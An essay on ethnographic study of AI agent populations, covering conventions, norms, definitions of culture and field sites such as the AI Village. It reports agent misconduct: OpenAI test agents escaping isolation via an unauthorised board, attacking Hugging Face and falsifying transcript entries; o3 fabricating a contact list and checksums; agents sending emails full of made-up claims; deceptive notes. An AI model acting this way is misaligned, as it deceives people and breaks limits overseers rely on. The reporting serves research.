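# Ethnography of AI agents and the question of whether they can have culture

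## What ethnography, convention and culture mean

Ethnography studies a group by staying with it for a long time, observing its members closely in their own setting, and writing an interpretation of what they do. Anthropologists developed it for human communities. In the mid-2020s a few observers began applying it to groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that take many actions in a row towards a goal and often exchange messages while they work. Over days or weeks, such groups seem to develop names, working rules and divisions of labour that no person gave them.

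One question is whether ethnography can reliably document what a group of AI agents develops among its members. Another is whether it would matter to the people who study such groups if culture required life, so that no group of agents could have one. Anthropologists who write about AI have mostly asked other questions. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveys work that treats AI systems as products of human culture and examines how people build, interpret and live with them. Treating the agents themselves as members of a group is newer, and whether it makes sense depends largely on what one means by "convention", "norm" and "culture".

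### Agents and their memory

The agents run on language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to respond to text with text. To make an agent, developers connect a model to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a prompt, often writes some reasoning (a reasoning trace), and issues an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, then the loop repeats. The stored record of a run is called a transcript. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Usually, nothing that happens during a session changes the model itself, so an agent can carry information into the next session only as text.

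In the AI Village, a long-running public project in which 27 agents pursue goals set for them or chosen by them, this text is a prompt that each agent receives at the start of a session. According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the prompt covers who the agent is, what the Village is, its tools, its current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a little of its computer history. After 40 actions, the agent must decide what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Conclusions tend to survive this process better than the doubts and reasoning behind them, so a later session can begin with "I checked the document thoroughly" and no record of how thorough the check was.

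The Village agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. A population is any set of agents that can affect one another in such ways or through a common environment. Members that run on copies of one model, or on models that learned from similar text, share habits and preferences before they interact. This shared training has no close parallel in a human village.

An invented example makes the definitions below easier to compare. Six agents maintain a folder of spreadsheets. One adds "harbour" to the name of a finished spreadsheet. Another agent sees the name, leaves that file alone and adds "harbour" to a file of its own. Two weeks later all six do this, several memory files contain the line "harbour = do not edit", and a new agent picks up the habit from the file names.

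### Ethnography as a procedure

The usual model for ethnographic fieldwork is Bronislaw Malinowski's study of the Kula, a ceremonial exchange of shell valuables among island communities off New Guinea. He made three expeditions to the region between 1914 and 1918. In *Argonauts of the Western Pacific*, Malinowski (1922) argued that the ethnographer should above all camp in the village, far enough from other Europeans that the villagers become his ordinary company. He can then see quarrels, cures and magical rites as they happen instead of seeking out reports of them. The villagers also grew used to Malinowski, and he judged that he had stopped disturbing the life he had come to observe. He kept breaking the rules of good manners, and the villagers' corrections taught him rules that nobody would have thought to list.

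Fieldworkers commonly jot down a few words on the spot and write them up later, as Oxford University Press' *Ethnography* explains in its outline for students. Malinowski wanted ethnographers to keep a diary from their first days in the field, because newcomers notice small peculiarities that later become too familiar to stand out. He wanted the diary to record both ordinary events and departures from them, so that readers could see the range of normal behaviour. He also insisted that ethnographers clearly separate what they saw or heard from what they inferred. His own book contains a month-by-month table of the Kula events he witnessed, including a failed attempt to sail to another island.

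Malinowski learned little by asking people for their rules in the abstract, such as how the village punished criminals. A real case, however, started an argument in which people took sides and revealed what they thought proper. Conduct is less orderly than even a well-stated rule, so Malinowski compared stated custom with what people did. He noted who turned up, whether they performed a rite earnestly or as a chore, and where they made exceptions.

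The ethnographer must also distinguish insiders' terms, the categories that members themselves use, from categories that the observer brings. Anthropologists call the first "emic" and the second "etic". Diggit Magazine describes ethnographic analysis as finding the internal logic of a social system without imposing outside standards on it. In the invented population, "harbour" is an insider's term. An engineer reading the folder might translate it as "file lock", but that would be wrong because a lock prevents editing and "harbour" only discourages it.

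In *Ethnography*, Howell (2018) calls the method inductive and open-ended, meaning that the fieldworker studies what matters to the community rather than arriving with hypotheses to test. Malinowski also objected to setting out to prove a theory, but he thought a fieldworker with many theoretical problems in mind would see more. He wrote at least half a dozen outlines of the Kula during and between his expeditions, and each exposed gaps that led him to make further observations. This process helps catch errors, but it relies on the observer to check his own work.

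On the most influential account, such notes become ethnography through "thick description". Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, took the phrase and an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract the eyelids of their right eyes. One has an involuntary twitch. The other is deliberately winking at a friend to convey a particular message in an established code, without the rest of the company knowing. A camera would record the same movement in both cases. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends, and may practise the parody at home in front of a mirror. A thin description of any of these acts is that a boy contracted his eyelids. A thick description identifies the act as a twitch, a wink, a parody or a rehearsal, which is possible only by reference to the code that makes them different acts.

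Geertz added a case from his field notes. In Morocco in 1912, robbers from a Berber tribe attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and took his goods. Cohen and the sheikh who protected him under a traditional trade pact seized the tribe's flock and negotiated damages of five hundred sheep, which Cohen drove home. The French, who had outlawed the pact, decided he was spying for rebels, jailed him and took the sheep. Each party had its own understanding of what the sheep were. Geertz heard the story in 1968, so even his raw notes contained an informant's interpretation of other people's interpretations.

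The twitch has a counterpart among agents. An agent that writes "harbour" in a file name may be telling the others to leave the file alone. It may also be continuing a pattern, because language models readily extend patterns in their prompts, and this prompt lists file names that end in "harbour". The folder would look the same either way. An ethnographer would need other evidence, such as whether the agent uses the word when no other file in view carries it, and what happens when someone edits a file marked "harbour". Geertz regarded this kind of work as interpretation in search of meaning rather than experiment in search of laws. That leaves open how to choose between two thick descriptions that both fit the notes.

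### Conventions and norms

Part of the harbour habit can be described without interpreting its meaning, and philosophers have a more exact vocabulary for that part. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts from coordination problems, in which several people each do best by correctly predicting what the others will do and acting on that prediction. For example, when a telephone call drops, one person should ring back while the other waits. On a two-lane road, it matters little which side people drive on, as long as everyone picks the same one.

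Suppose agents A and B must both mark their finished files, and a mark protects a file only if both use the same word. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B writes "harbour" | B writes "final" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "harbour"** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes "final"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to write "harbour" with probability *p*, then A's expected payoff is *p* from writing "harbour" and 1 − *p* from writing "final". A should write "harbour" whenever *p* is greater than one half. Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, which means that neither agent can gain by switching alone. Matching on either word has the same payoff, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to write, and that expectation usually comes from what happened last time. Some equilibria can also be better than others. In one of Lewis's tables, two people can meet at any of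 three places, worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to each of them, and all three meetings are equilibria. A population can therefore settle on a word that is worse than an alternative and keep using it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. A regularity in how members of a population behave in some recurrent situation is a convention if and only if the following are true, and are common knowledge among the members:

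- everyone conforms to the regularity;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would prefer that all conform to some other, incompatible regularity, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Several philosophers have criticized this demanding requirement. Tyler Burge objected to a different one, that participants know of an alternative. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their language would still be conventional.

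These criticisms help anyone who studies agents, since it is hard to see how an observer would establish common knowledge among six language models. A lighter definition keeps the core of Lewis's idea, on which a convention is a regularity that members of a population follow because others do, when another regularity would have served as well. If A and B run on the same model, both might write "final" on every file without ever seeing each other's work. Their choices would match each time, but they would have no convention, because neither agent's choice depends on the other's.

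*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a convention can involve just one person. Lewis's successors assumed that it takes a group, and Andrei Marmor's reason was that a single individual is not ignorant of his own past behaviour, so he has nothing to coordinate. The paper responds with ordinary cases of forgetting. Kate takes a pill during the night if she happens to be awake, but by morning she cannot remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a signal to her later self. The opposite signal would have worked equally well, so her habit solves a coordination problem in an arbitrary way. The paper is about people, but an agent that begins each session from a summary is in much the same position as Kate. "Harbour = do not edit" could begin as a convention between one agent's sessions before any other agent reads it, so a stable habit in a single agent's files is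 weak evidence about the population.

Norms add pressure from other people's expectations. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) defines a behavioural rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that those who expect them to follow the rule may punish a breach or reward compliance. Punishment is informal and ranges from gossip to ostracism.

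On this account, norms deal with conflicts of interest and conventions deal with coordination. Suppose an agent can save time by editing someone else's harboured spreadsheet when it ought to make a copy. With the payoffs from Bicchieri's standard example, two agents that both respect the mark get 3 each, and two that both ignore it get 1 each. If only one ignores it, that agent gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will ignore the mark whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A norm follower most prefers that both respect the mark, then that both ignore it, then being the only one to ignore it, and last being the only one to respect it. With that ranking, each agent does best by matching the other, so the norm turns the conflict into a coordination problem, but only as long as each expects the other to comply.

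Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. People who break an established regularity act against others' preferences and seem to act against their own, and they attract reproach or distrust. Margaret Gilbert replied that this tendency does not make normativity part of what a convention is. Observers of agents can usefully distinguish norms from conventions by a visible sign, counting a convention or rule as a norm when members expect one another to follow it and respond when someone breaks it. If an agent edits a harboured file and another restores the old version and complains in the chat, the habit of leaving such files alone has become a norm.

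The sign is imperfect. Bicchieri points out that a prohibition everybody obeys leaves nothing to see. She cites Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. Their norm of reciprocity shaped a good deal of behaviour that involved no reciprocity. She also treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions, which may stay unnoticed until something challenges them. To find out whether someone tells the truth because others do, we consider what that person would do if others began to lie. This is mostly a thought experiment with people, but an investigator can set up the situation for agents and observe what they do.

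### Three definitions of culture

Scholars have no comparable agreement on what culture means. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, note that some stretch the concept to cover all of human experience while others find it incoherent. Geertz counted eleven definitions in about twenty-seven pages of one anthropology textbook. Three are enough to show where scholars disagree.

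The oldest of these definitions is a list. In *Primitive Culture* (1871), Edward Tylor described culture as a complex whole that includes knowledge, belief, art, morals, law, custom, and any other capabilities and habits that man acquires as a member of society. The harbour habit fits easily enough if six agents count as a society. The late arrival acquired it by joining the group, and it would count as a minor custom. But Tylor's definition gives no way to tell whether the habit matters, and Geertz complained that it had come to obscure more than it revealed.

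For Geertz, culture consists of "webs of significance" that people have spun and in which they are suspended. The webs are public because they lie in what people do and how others interpret it, so an ethnographer can study them without looking inside anyone's head. By this standard, the spread of "harbour" through the folder is weak evidence of culture. An ethnographer would want to know what the agents use the word to convey. Suppose one agent renames an abandoned spreadsheet "shipwreck", the others understand why, and one of them comments that a newcomer's careless edit has "sunk" a file. "Harbour" would then belong to a small web of meanings, and a case for culture could begin. If the agents only use "harbour" as a flag to stop edits, there is little to interpret.

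Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped to found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, define culture as information that can affect individuals' behaviour and that they acquire from other members of their species by teaching, imitation or other social transmission. The harbour habit clearly fits this definition, and the evidence comes from tracing which file names each agent had seen before it first used the word. The definition depends on the habit's origin, not its meaning. If the person running the project had put the rule into each agent's instructions separately, the file names would be the same, but the habit would not count as something the agents had learned from one another.

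Boyd and Richerson's definition fits a broad sense of culture, in which culture is behaviour or information that spreads through a population by learning from others, and persists. Geertz's fits a narrow sense, in which culture is the shared meanings and practices through which members make sense of their lives. Tylor's inventory includes elements of both without separating them. Two people may therefore agree about every fact in the transcripts even though one finds culture among agents in the broad sense and the other denies it in the narrow sense.

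All three definitions mention living beings. Tylor wrote of man, Geertz of an animal, and Boyd and Richerson of a species. They may have used these words only because there were no other candidates for culture at the time, or being alive may be a condition of having culture. According to the living-creatures objection, it is a condition, so AI agents cannot have culture, whatever names and rules they come to share.

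## Choosing which agents to observe, and from what position

A habit like the invented "harbour" label can spread only if agents come across one another's work, and an observer can follow it only if the agents stay together for a while and leave a record. Some large collections of agents don't meet the first condition. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, written after an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, describes a research cluster in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 instances of two models. Most of the instances worked alone and could not exchange messages, so they were hardly a population.

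### Comparing sites

Size can also be a drawback where agents do meet. Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* records 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and describes how the site went from empty to lively to full of spam in little more than a week. Simulated worlds are smaller and easier to control. For *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) built a virtual café for ten agents. The AI Village is somewhere between the two. It has few agents, but it has run for a long time, and they use real computers connected to the internet.

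| | AI Village | Moltbook | Simulated café | OpenAI's research cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Running time** | Weekdays since April 2025 | Just over a week before spam took over | 75 time steps | Separate runs, mostly one agent each |
| **Memory** | A file that each agent rewrites and keeps from goal to goal | Depends on each owner's set-up | Lasts for the simulation | No channel for sharing it |
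| **Newcomers** | New models join on release; few old ones leave | Arrive constantly | None | Do not meet older members |
| **Models** | Many, from rival companies | Many; owners choose | Researchers choose | Two |
| **Human involvement** | A goal and 1–4 steering messages in a typical week | Owners direct their agents to varying degrees | A researcher takes part; scripted events disrupt the café | Agents have no option to contact researchers |
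| **Record** | Open to researchers on request, with omissions | Public posts, private instructions | Published code and selected dialogue | Held by the company |

The Village's main advantage is continuity. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, its staff rarely remove agents because they want to see what culture emerges and whether it shifts over months and between very different goals. New models join alongside old ones, so an observer can check whether a newcomer picks up an existing habit. TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents leave written artefacts for their successors, is better suited than the Village to studying whether a habit would outlive all the agents that started it. The Village also usually splits its chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest, so anyone tracing how a word spread would need to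 know which agents were in each room.

Observing a mixture of models also helps. When a phrase passes from a Gemini agent to a Claude agent, a shared model cannot explain the match, although the two may have learned from similar text. But the Village normally has only one instance of each model, with one history. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro filled its memory with reports of interface errors and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. A fresh copy might not have developed this habit, and the Village record alone cannot show whether it would have.

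Human involvement has varied a great deal. In the first months any viewer could write in the group chat, and people helped the agents, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Staff later closed the chat to viewers. When staff repeated a 2025 fundraising goal in 2026, the agents raised less money despite being more capable. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this partly to the missing human helpers, though the novelty of an AI fundraiser had also faded. The agents still read the web and receive emails, so Binksmith says only that they "probably" invented their strategies themselves.

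Researchers can request more than a year of AI Village transcripts. AI Village describes the dataset as a nearly verbatim copy of the project's database, but it leaves out the logs that contain the exact prompts. This omission matters because some agents receive special instructions. For instance, staff told the Gemini agents never to make more than one tool call in a response. If Binksmith had not published this instruction, an observer might have mistaken the agents' restraint for a custom of their own.

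### The contact list that never existed

In spring 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 had the job of finding a venue. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how o3 invented a budget, a phone and then a mailing list of 93 people. When o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story. All four agents then tried to recover the file's contents.

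Viewers repeatedly told the agents that there had never been a list, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. According to AI Digest's log of the goal, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported checksums (digital fingerprints) for files that were not there. Binksmith eventually wrote to the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated the list and that all of them had then recorded it in memory. The agents gave up the search, and 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park.

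Tekofsky attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, in which the agents went along with a confident colleague, and says every agent lost more than eight hours to it. The project's accounts do not quite match on timing. One describes four days of continuous searching, while the log shows viewers disputing the list on day 63 and Binksmith correcting the agents on day 73. A language model wrote the log's summary, which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, so a researcher would have to go back to the transcripts to reconstruct how the belief spread.

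A one-session test would probably have caught o3's invention but missed its spread. The false belief passed through chat, a file and several memories, and it outlasted the sessions in which the agents acquired it. That makes it at least a short-lived case of culture in the broad sense. It is not a convention, because the agents did not settle on the list from among several options that would have worked equally well. Nor can one case show how often beliefs spread this way. During the same project, Gemini emailed the others an image for the story, and they all ignored it. The staff could not explain why the belief entered the group's memory and the image did not. Tekofsky therefore treats Village events as existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not that it would happen again.

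Outside observers have found other beliefs that spread among the agents. Kozobarich, who followed the daily runs without belonging to the project, describes the Village as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes two Gemini agents that gave grand names to supposed faults in their computers, such as "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization". These names look like insiders' terms. Binksmith told the agents that most of the problems were user error. Even so, Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Claude agents gradually accept that the environment was broken and so stop attempting tasks they could have done. They call their account far from rigorous, and they do not report how many agents used the terms or for how long.

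Kozobarich also describes a day the agents spent looking for another document that did not exist. When humans told them so, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. A history of the Village written by Claude Opus 4.5 later called the incident "a formative moment", in which agents chose to trust their collective experience. This sounds like a founding story, but an ethnographer would want to see other agents refer to it before calling it shared, because Kozobarich also observed that the agents write histories that nobody reads.

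### Watching unseen

Kozobarich and Horwitz mostly watched from afar, without questioning or directing the agents. The chaos of the open chat makes the appeal of this position clear, but an observer who only watches cannot ask what something means. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes a project in which Claude Opus 4.5 added 44 fragments of text and then stopped. As the silence lengthened, the other agents decided that it was intentional. An observer can record their interpretation but cannot ask Opus 4.5 whether it was right. An observer also cannot break a rule and learn from the response, as Malinowski did by accident.

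Even when an observer stays out of the chat, the agents may act as if they are being watched, because their prompts describe what the Village is. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 they more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and quotes Gemini 3 Pro giving the date "in this simulation". These remarks don't establish that agents behave differently when they suspect a test, but they make it unsafe to assume that the Village shows what agents do in private.

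### Joining as a human

Zhang and colleagues put a researcher inside two simulated communities. In the first, thirty agents discussed a planned waste incinerator. Ten began as environmental advocates, ten as supporters of economic growth and ten as neutral residents. The researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals. When the researcher made a factual case for the environment, 90% of the neutral agents took that side. The factual case for growth persuaded few agents and lowered trust in the researcher.

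The team then repeated the experiment with three other models, measuring each agent's final stance from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection). The average was above the neutral value of 4 for all four models, even when the researcher had argued for growth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' own leanings, acquired in training, can override the roles that a prompt assigns. Someone argued for a side in every condition, so the experiment does not cleanly separate these leanings from the effect of the discussion. Researchers who take part still have reason for caution, because agents that come to share their view may have favoured it from the start.

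Another measure was the share of agents that moved by at least one point despite rating their trust in the researcher at 3 or less out of 7. This share reached 40% for GPT-4o under emotional appeals for growth. The paper's abstract contrasts this with a rate of zero in smaller models, which is true of Llama-3.1-8B but not of the similarly sized Qwen-3-8B, which had rates of 6.7% and 3.3% in two of its four conditions.

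Zhang and colleagues call their study of the second community, the café, a "longitudinal virtual ethnography". Each of the ten agents had an assigned role, such as owner, staff member, regular, student, tourist or cleaner, and began with set attitudes towards the others. The researcher entered as a temporary worker, only watched and listened for the first 25 steps, and held informal interviews for the next 25. In the last 25, scripted events disrupted the café while the researcher recorded how relationships changed.

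The assigned hierarchy soon weakened. Leo Zhang, a regular customer, formed a clique with another agent, Jonas Müller, and dominated conversation for a time. The owner, Eleanor Finch, lost influence. Leo later stormed over to the bar to attack another agent's defence of order. Their argument split the clique, and Jonas sided with Mason Liu, who proposed that the group agree on common frameworks. Other agents repeated and paraphrased Mason's words, including "alignment" and "shared values". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the group building a new soft order through language.

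The dialogue supports the claim that alliances changed, but the evidence for new norms is weaker. The study describes no case in which an agent broke with the new order and others responded. Language models also readily produce phrases like "alignment" and "shared values" without Mason's influence. The paper's chronology is inconsistent, since the confrontation at the bar begins at step 61 but a sudden silence interrupts it at step 56. At 75 steps, the study is also short for longitudinal work compared with Malinowski's three expeditions.

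The researcher also became part of the events. Eleanor asked whether an observer might reshape the space more than its participants do. The researcher took this as the end of pure observation and moved on to another agent, and Leo then broke off a conversation to intervene. The researcher next spoke to the whole café about the many selves each of them carried. According to the paper, the conflict escalated. Eleanor's question may have been in character for a café owner in a story about power, so it is weak evidence that agents detect observers, though it is better evidence that a group of agents can take up an observer's words.

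### Observing humans and agents together

On social media, agents and people may take part in the same conversation. In *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston (2025) adapted netnography, the ethnography of online communities, to such settings. Their "hybrid netnography" counts both humans and AI agents as participants who shape a community's ideas and stories. The researchers attended live audio sessions on X, read exchanges between agents, watched a livestream of agents telling stories, and examined Spore.fun, a game in which agents reproduce or die according to the value of their crypto tokens.

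Chaffer and colleagues began their main example by searching for "Incentivized Symbiosis", a phrase from the title of an article they had published on 8 December 2024. On 25 December they found several agents using it with one another in a thread about AI and decentralised technology. They chose exchanges that were engaging and kept to a coherent theme. This procedure can show that an idea is circulating, but not how common such exchanges are, because it leaves out the less engaging or coherent ones. Chaffer and colleagues admit that their selection may be biased and that many of the exchanges lacked depth. They also suspect that some agents used buzzwords to promote tokens. Hybrid netnography is therefore still mostly a proposal about whom to include, and would need a sampling rule to support claims about a whole community.

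### Sending an agent

An observer can also send their own agent. Antikythera asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a system for personal AI agents, to act as an anthropologist of Moltbook. It returned with a vocabulary for an agent's existence, in which "session-death" meant the end of a session, "context-horizon" meant the point beyond which an agent loses its past, and "Irth" meant the moment when a template becomes a self.

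An agent anthropologist can read far more posts than a person can, and can join sites where only agents may post. But it may share its informants' training, and it writes fluently in their style. The published account does not show how many Moltbook agents used each term or whether they picked it up from one another. "Irth" could be a common word, one agent's coinage or the anthropologist's embellishment. A human would have to find the original posts and count the users before treating any of these as insiders' terms.

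### What participation can mean

A human participant in a busy population will miss most of what happens. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that the agent of that name sent 43,181 messages and took 358,414 computer actions over 419 days in the Village, or about one action every 20 seconds while it was running. At the same rate, 27 agents would take about 4,750 actions an hour. A participant therefore has to join selected conversations and read the rest later. A simulation that advances in steps can wait for a human to answer, but the setting is less natural.

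The familiarity that Malinowski relied on is also harder to build with an agent. An agent remembers an observer only if the observer is in its recent context or its notes, and those notes may be wrong. After Binksmith corrected the agents about their supposed bugs, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer could not. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini then recorded that it had debunked the bugs itself and left Binksmith out. A participant who has built trust with an agent should check its memory file before relying on that trust.

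Researchers can copy a simulated population, which they can't do with a human community, and compare a copy that has an observer with one that doesn't. They would need several runs of each, because agents may act differently even from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a comparison for the café. The Village is harder to copy because its agents deal with real websites and people, but its staff have run a partial version of this kind of comparison. In a contest to play computer games, agents told one another which games they were winning, and others switched to those games. Tekofsky reports that when staff repeated the contest without shared information, the agents kept playing whichever game they started with.

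A human observer can thus ask agents questions, break their rules and receive their corrections, but cannot live under the same conditions, starting each session with only a summary of earlier ones. To study that part of the agents' situation, the observer depends on records and on what the agents write about themselves.

### The people behind the agents

Recording agents also means recording the people they interact with. Village agents have had real email and social media accounts, and have written to charities, journalists and strangers. In two outreach efforts, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained made-up claims, and a few dozen arrived. Agents now need staff approval to contact real people, unless they are replying to someone who wrote to them. Staff approve a message only if it offers substantial value to the recipient. The public dataset excludes viewers' accounts,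 passwords and other secrets, and replaces some screenshots that contained personal information.

Chaffer and colleagues had no such filter. They assumed nobody in a public thread on X, human or AI, could reasonably expect privacy, and quoted agents by account name. That assumption is weak when an agent posts for its owner, who may have given it details about work or family for an errand and never seen the post that includes them. An ethnographer can usually describe a convention without naming the account, and can paraphrase a post if searching for its exact words would lead to the owner. Chaffer and colleagues also ask whether agents themselves should give consent, but leave the question open.

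### Ethnography of AI builders, and agents as assistants

Two other kinds of research have similar names. The older one studies the people who make computer systems. In *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich described fieldwork among artificial-life researchers, who wrote programs that some of them regarded as living things. He studied the researchers and the ideas about life that they built into their programs. Nick Seaver has studied recommender systems, the algorithms that suggest music or other products, and argues that they are inseparable from the social settings in which people build and use them. Work like this can help explain why a developer gave agents a certain prompt or goal, but it does not record what the agents then develop among themselves.

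The newer kind uses agents to study people. Artz (2026), in *From Digital Turn to Agentic Turn*, describes having three agents analyse the same set of interviews. One looked for organisational practice, another for links between technical systems and social arrangements, and the third for power. Artz compared their results, decided which disagreements reflected real alternatives and wrote the final analysis. He calls the method "multi-agent ethnography", although the agents are assistants and the subjects are the people interviewed. The agent that Antikythera sent to Moltbook was also an assistant, but it studied other agents.

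## Recording and interpreting what agents say and do

Malinowski had to write down whatever he wanted to keep, but the software that runs agents automatically stores most of what they do. The hard part is interpreting the stored text. It usually includes messages, actions, files and reasoning traces, which are evidence of different things.

### What each kind of record shows

A message is evidence that an agent told others something, but not that the claim is true or that anyone read it. To find out who read a message, an observer has to search the other agents' transcripts for the point where it enters their prompts. An agent's actions, together with the results the software returns, are the best evidence of what it did, but they don't establish its purpose, just as a camera filming Ryle's two boys couldn't show which one meant to wink. Files show what an agent left for others. Where earlier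 versions survive, an observer can also tell who changed a rule and when.

Reasoning traces seem to supply the purpose missing from a record of an agent's behavior, and sometimes they help a great deal. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), where agents compete for food, one agent left a public note warning that food was sparse in the south. Other agents took the note as considerate, but in its reasoning the agent described it as a trick to keep them away and leave itself a clear path. An observer without that reasoning would have recorded the note as a helpful act.

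A trace can influence what an agent does without correctly explaining why. A vast number of numerical operations produce a language model's output, including the trace, but the trace is not a log of those operations. The essayist Venkatesh Rao compares a trace to a mathematician's scratch paper, where thinking produces notes that then feed into further thinking. If one of the invented spreadsheet agents writes "the others want this file left alone", that sentence stays in its prompt. The agent may then act on the sentence, even if something quite different led it to write the words.

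Rao suggests changing the wording of the trace, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent's next actions change. If they do, the text affected them, though it may still be wrong about the reasons; otherwise, it probably had no effect. Anyone limited to stored records cannot run this test, and does better to compare the trace with the agent's conduct, as Malinowski did with statements of custom.

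### Reconstructing OpenAI's message board

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of test tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised shared board, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

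Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what these agents did between 7 and 13 July. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the other works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases, which are less useful to an ethnographer who wants to know the agents’ exact words.

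The main records were a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with their reasoning traces. On their first visit, the investigators worked with only about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could easily miss agents that used the board for other things. On the second visit, the investigators therefore picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

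OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that wrote them and identified the probable author of each of six more. Observers of other populations could use the same check, since it needs only a list of messages and a set of transcripts.

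Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These AI readers were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent gave a malicious change a harmless description, the AI reader's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but they expect some errors remain and could not rule out that the AI readers lied.

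The agents broke many rules during the incident, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified.

### Names, formats and rules

Messages on the board opened with "zz", usually followed by the message type, such as ASK or ANSWER. The names of the sender and recipient and the reply format often came next. The tool that agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. The agent that started the board may have taken the idea from an existing item whose name happened to begin with "zz". Other prefixes from the end of the alphabet would have worked as well if everyone had used them, so "zz" is a good candidate for a convention.

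Agents also gave themselves names, often based on their tasks. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but they later confirmed from a fuller set of transcripts that it usually did. On 13 July, however, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature, treating it only as a sign that the message was important.

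The history of mailboxes shows most clearly how a practice began and spread. On the evening of 9 July an agent set up a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and announced it to the others. Nobody used it. About five hours later an agent called 23619E had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, it noticed that mailboxes were not an existing convention and considered introducing them. A few minutes later it tried to leave a message in the mailbox of a colleague, 23619B, and found that 23619B didn't have one. About five hours after that, 23619B used 23619E's mailbox and then made its own. Later, another mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes an agent had inspected it, decided that the arrangement would save it from searching the whole board, and copied it. The transcripts let a reader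 distinguish the two separate inventions from the clear case of copying, which would have been impossible from the finished mailboxes alone.

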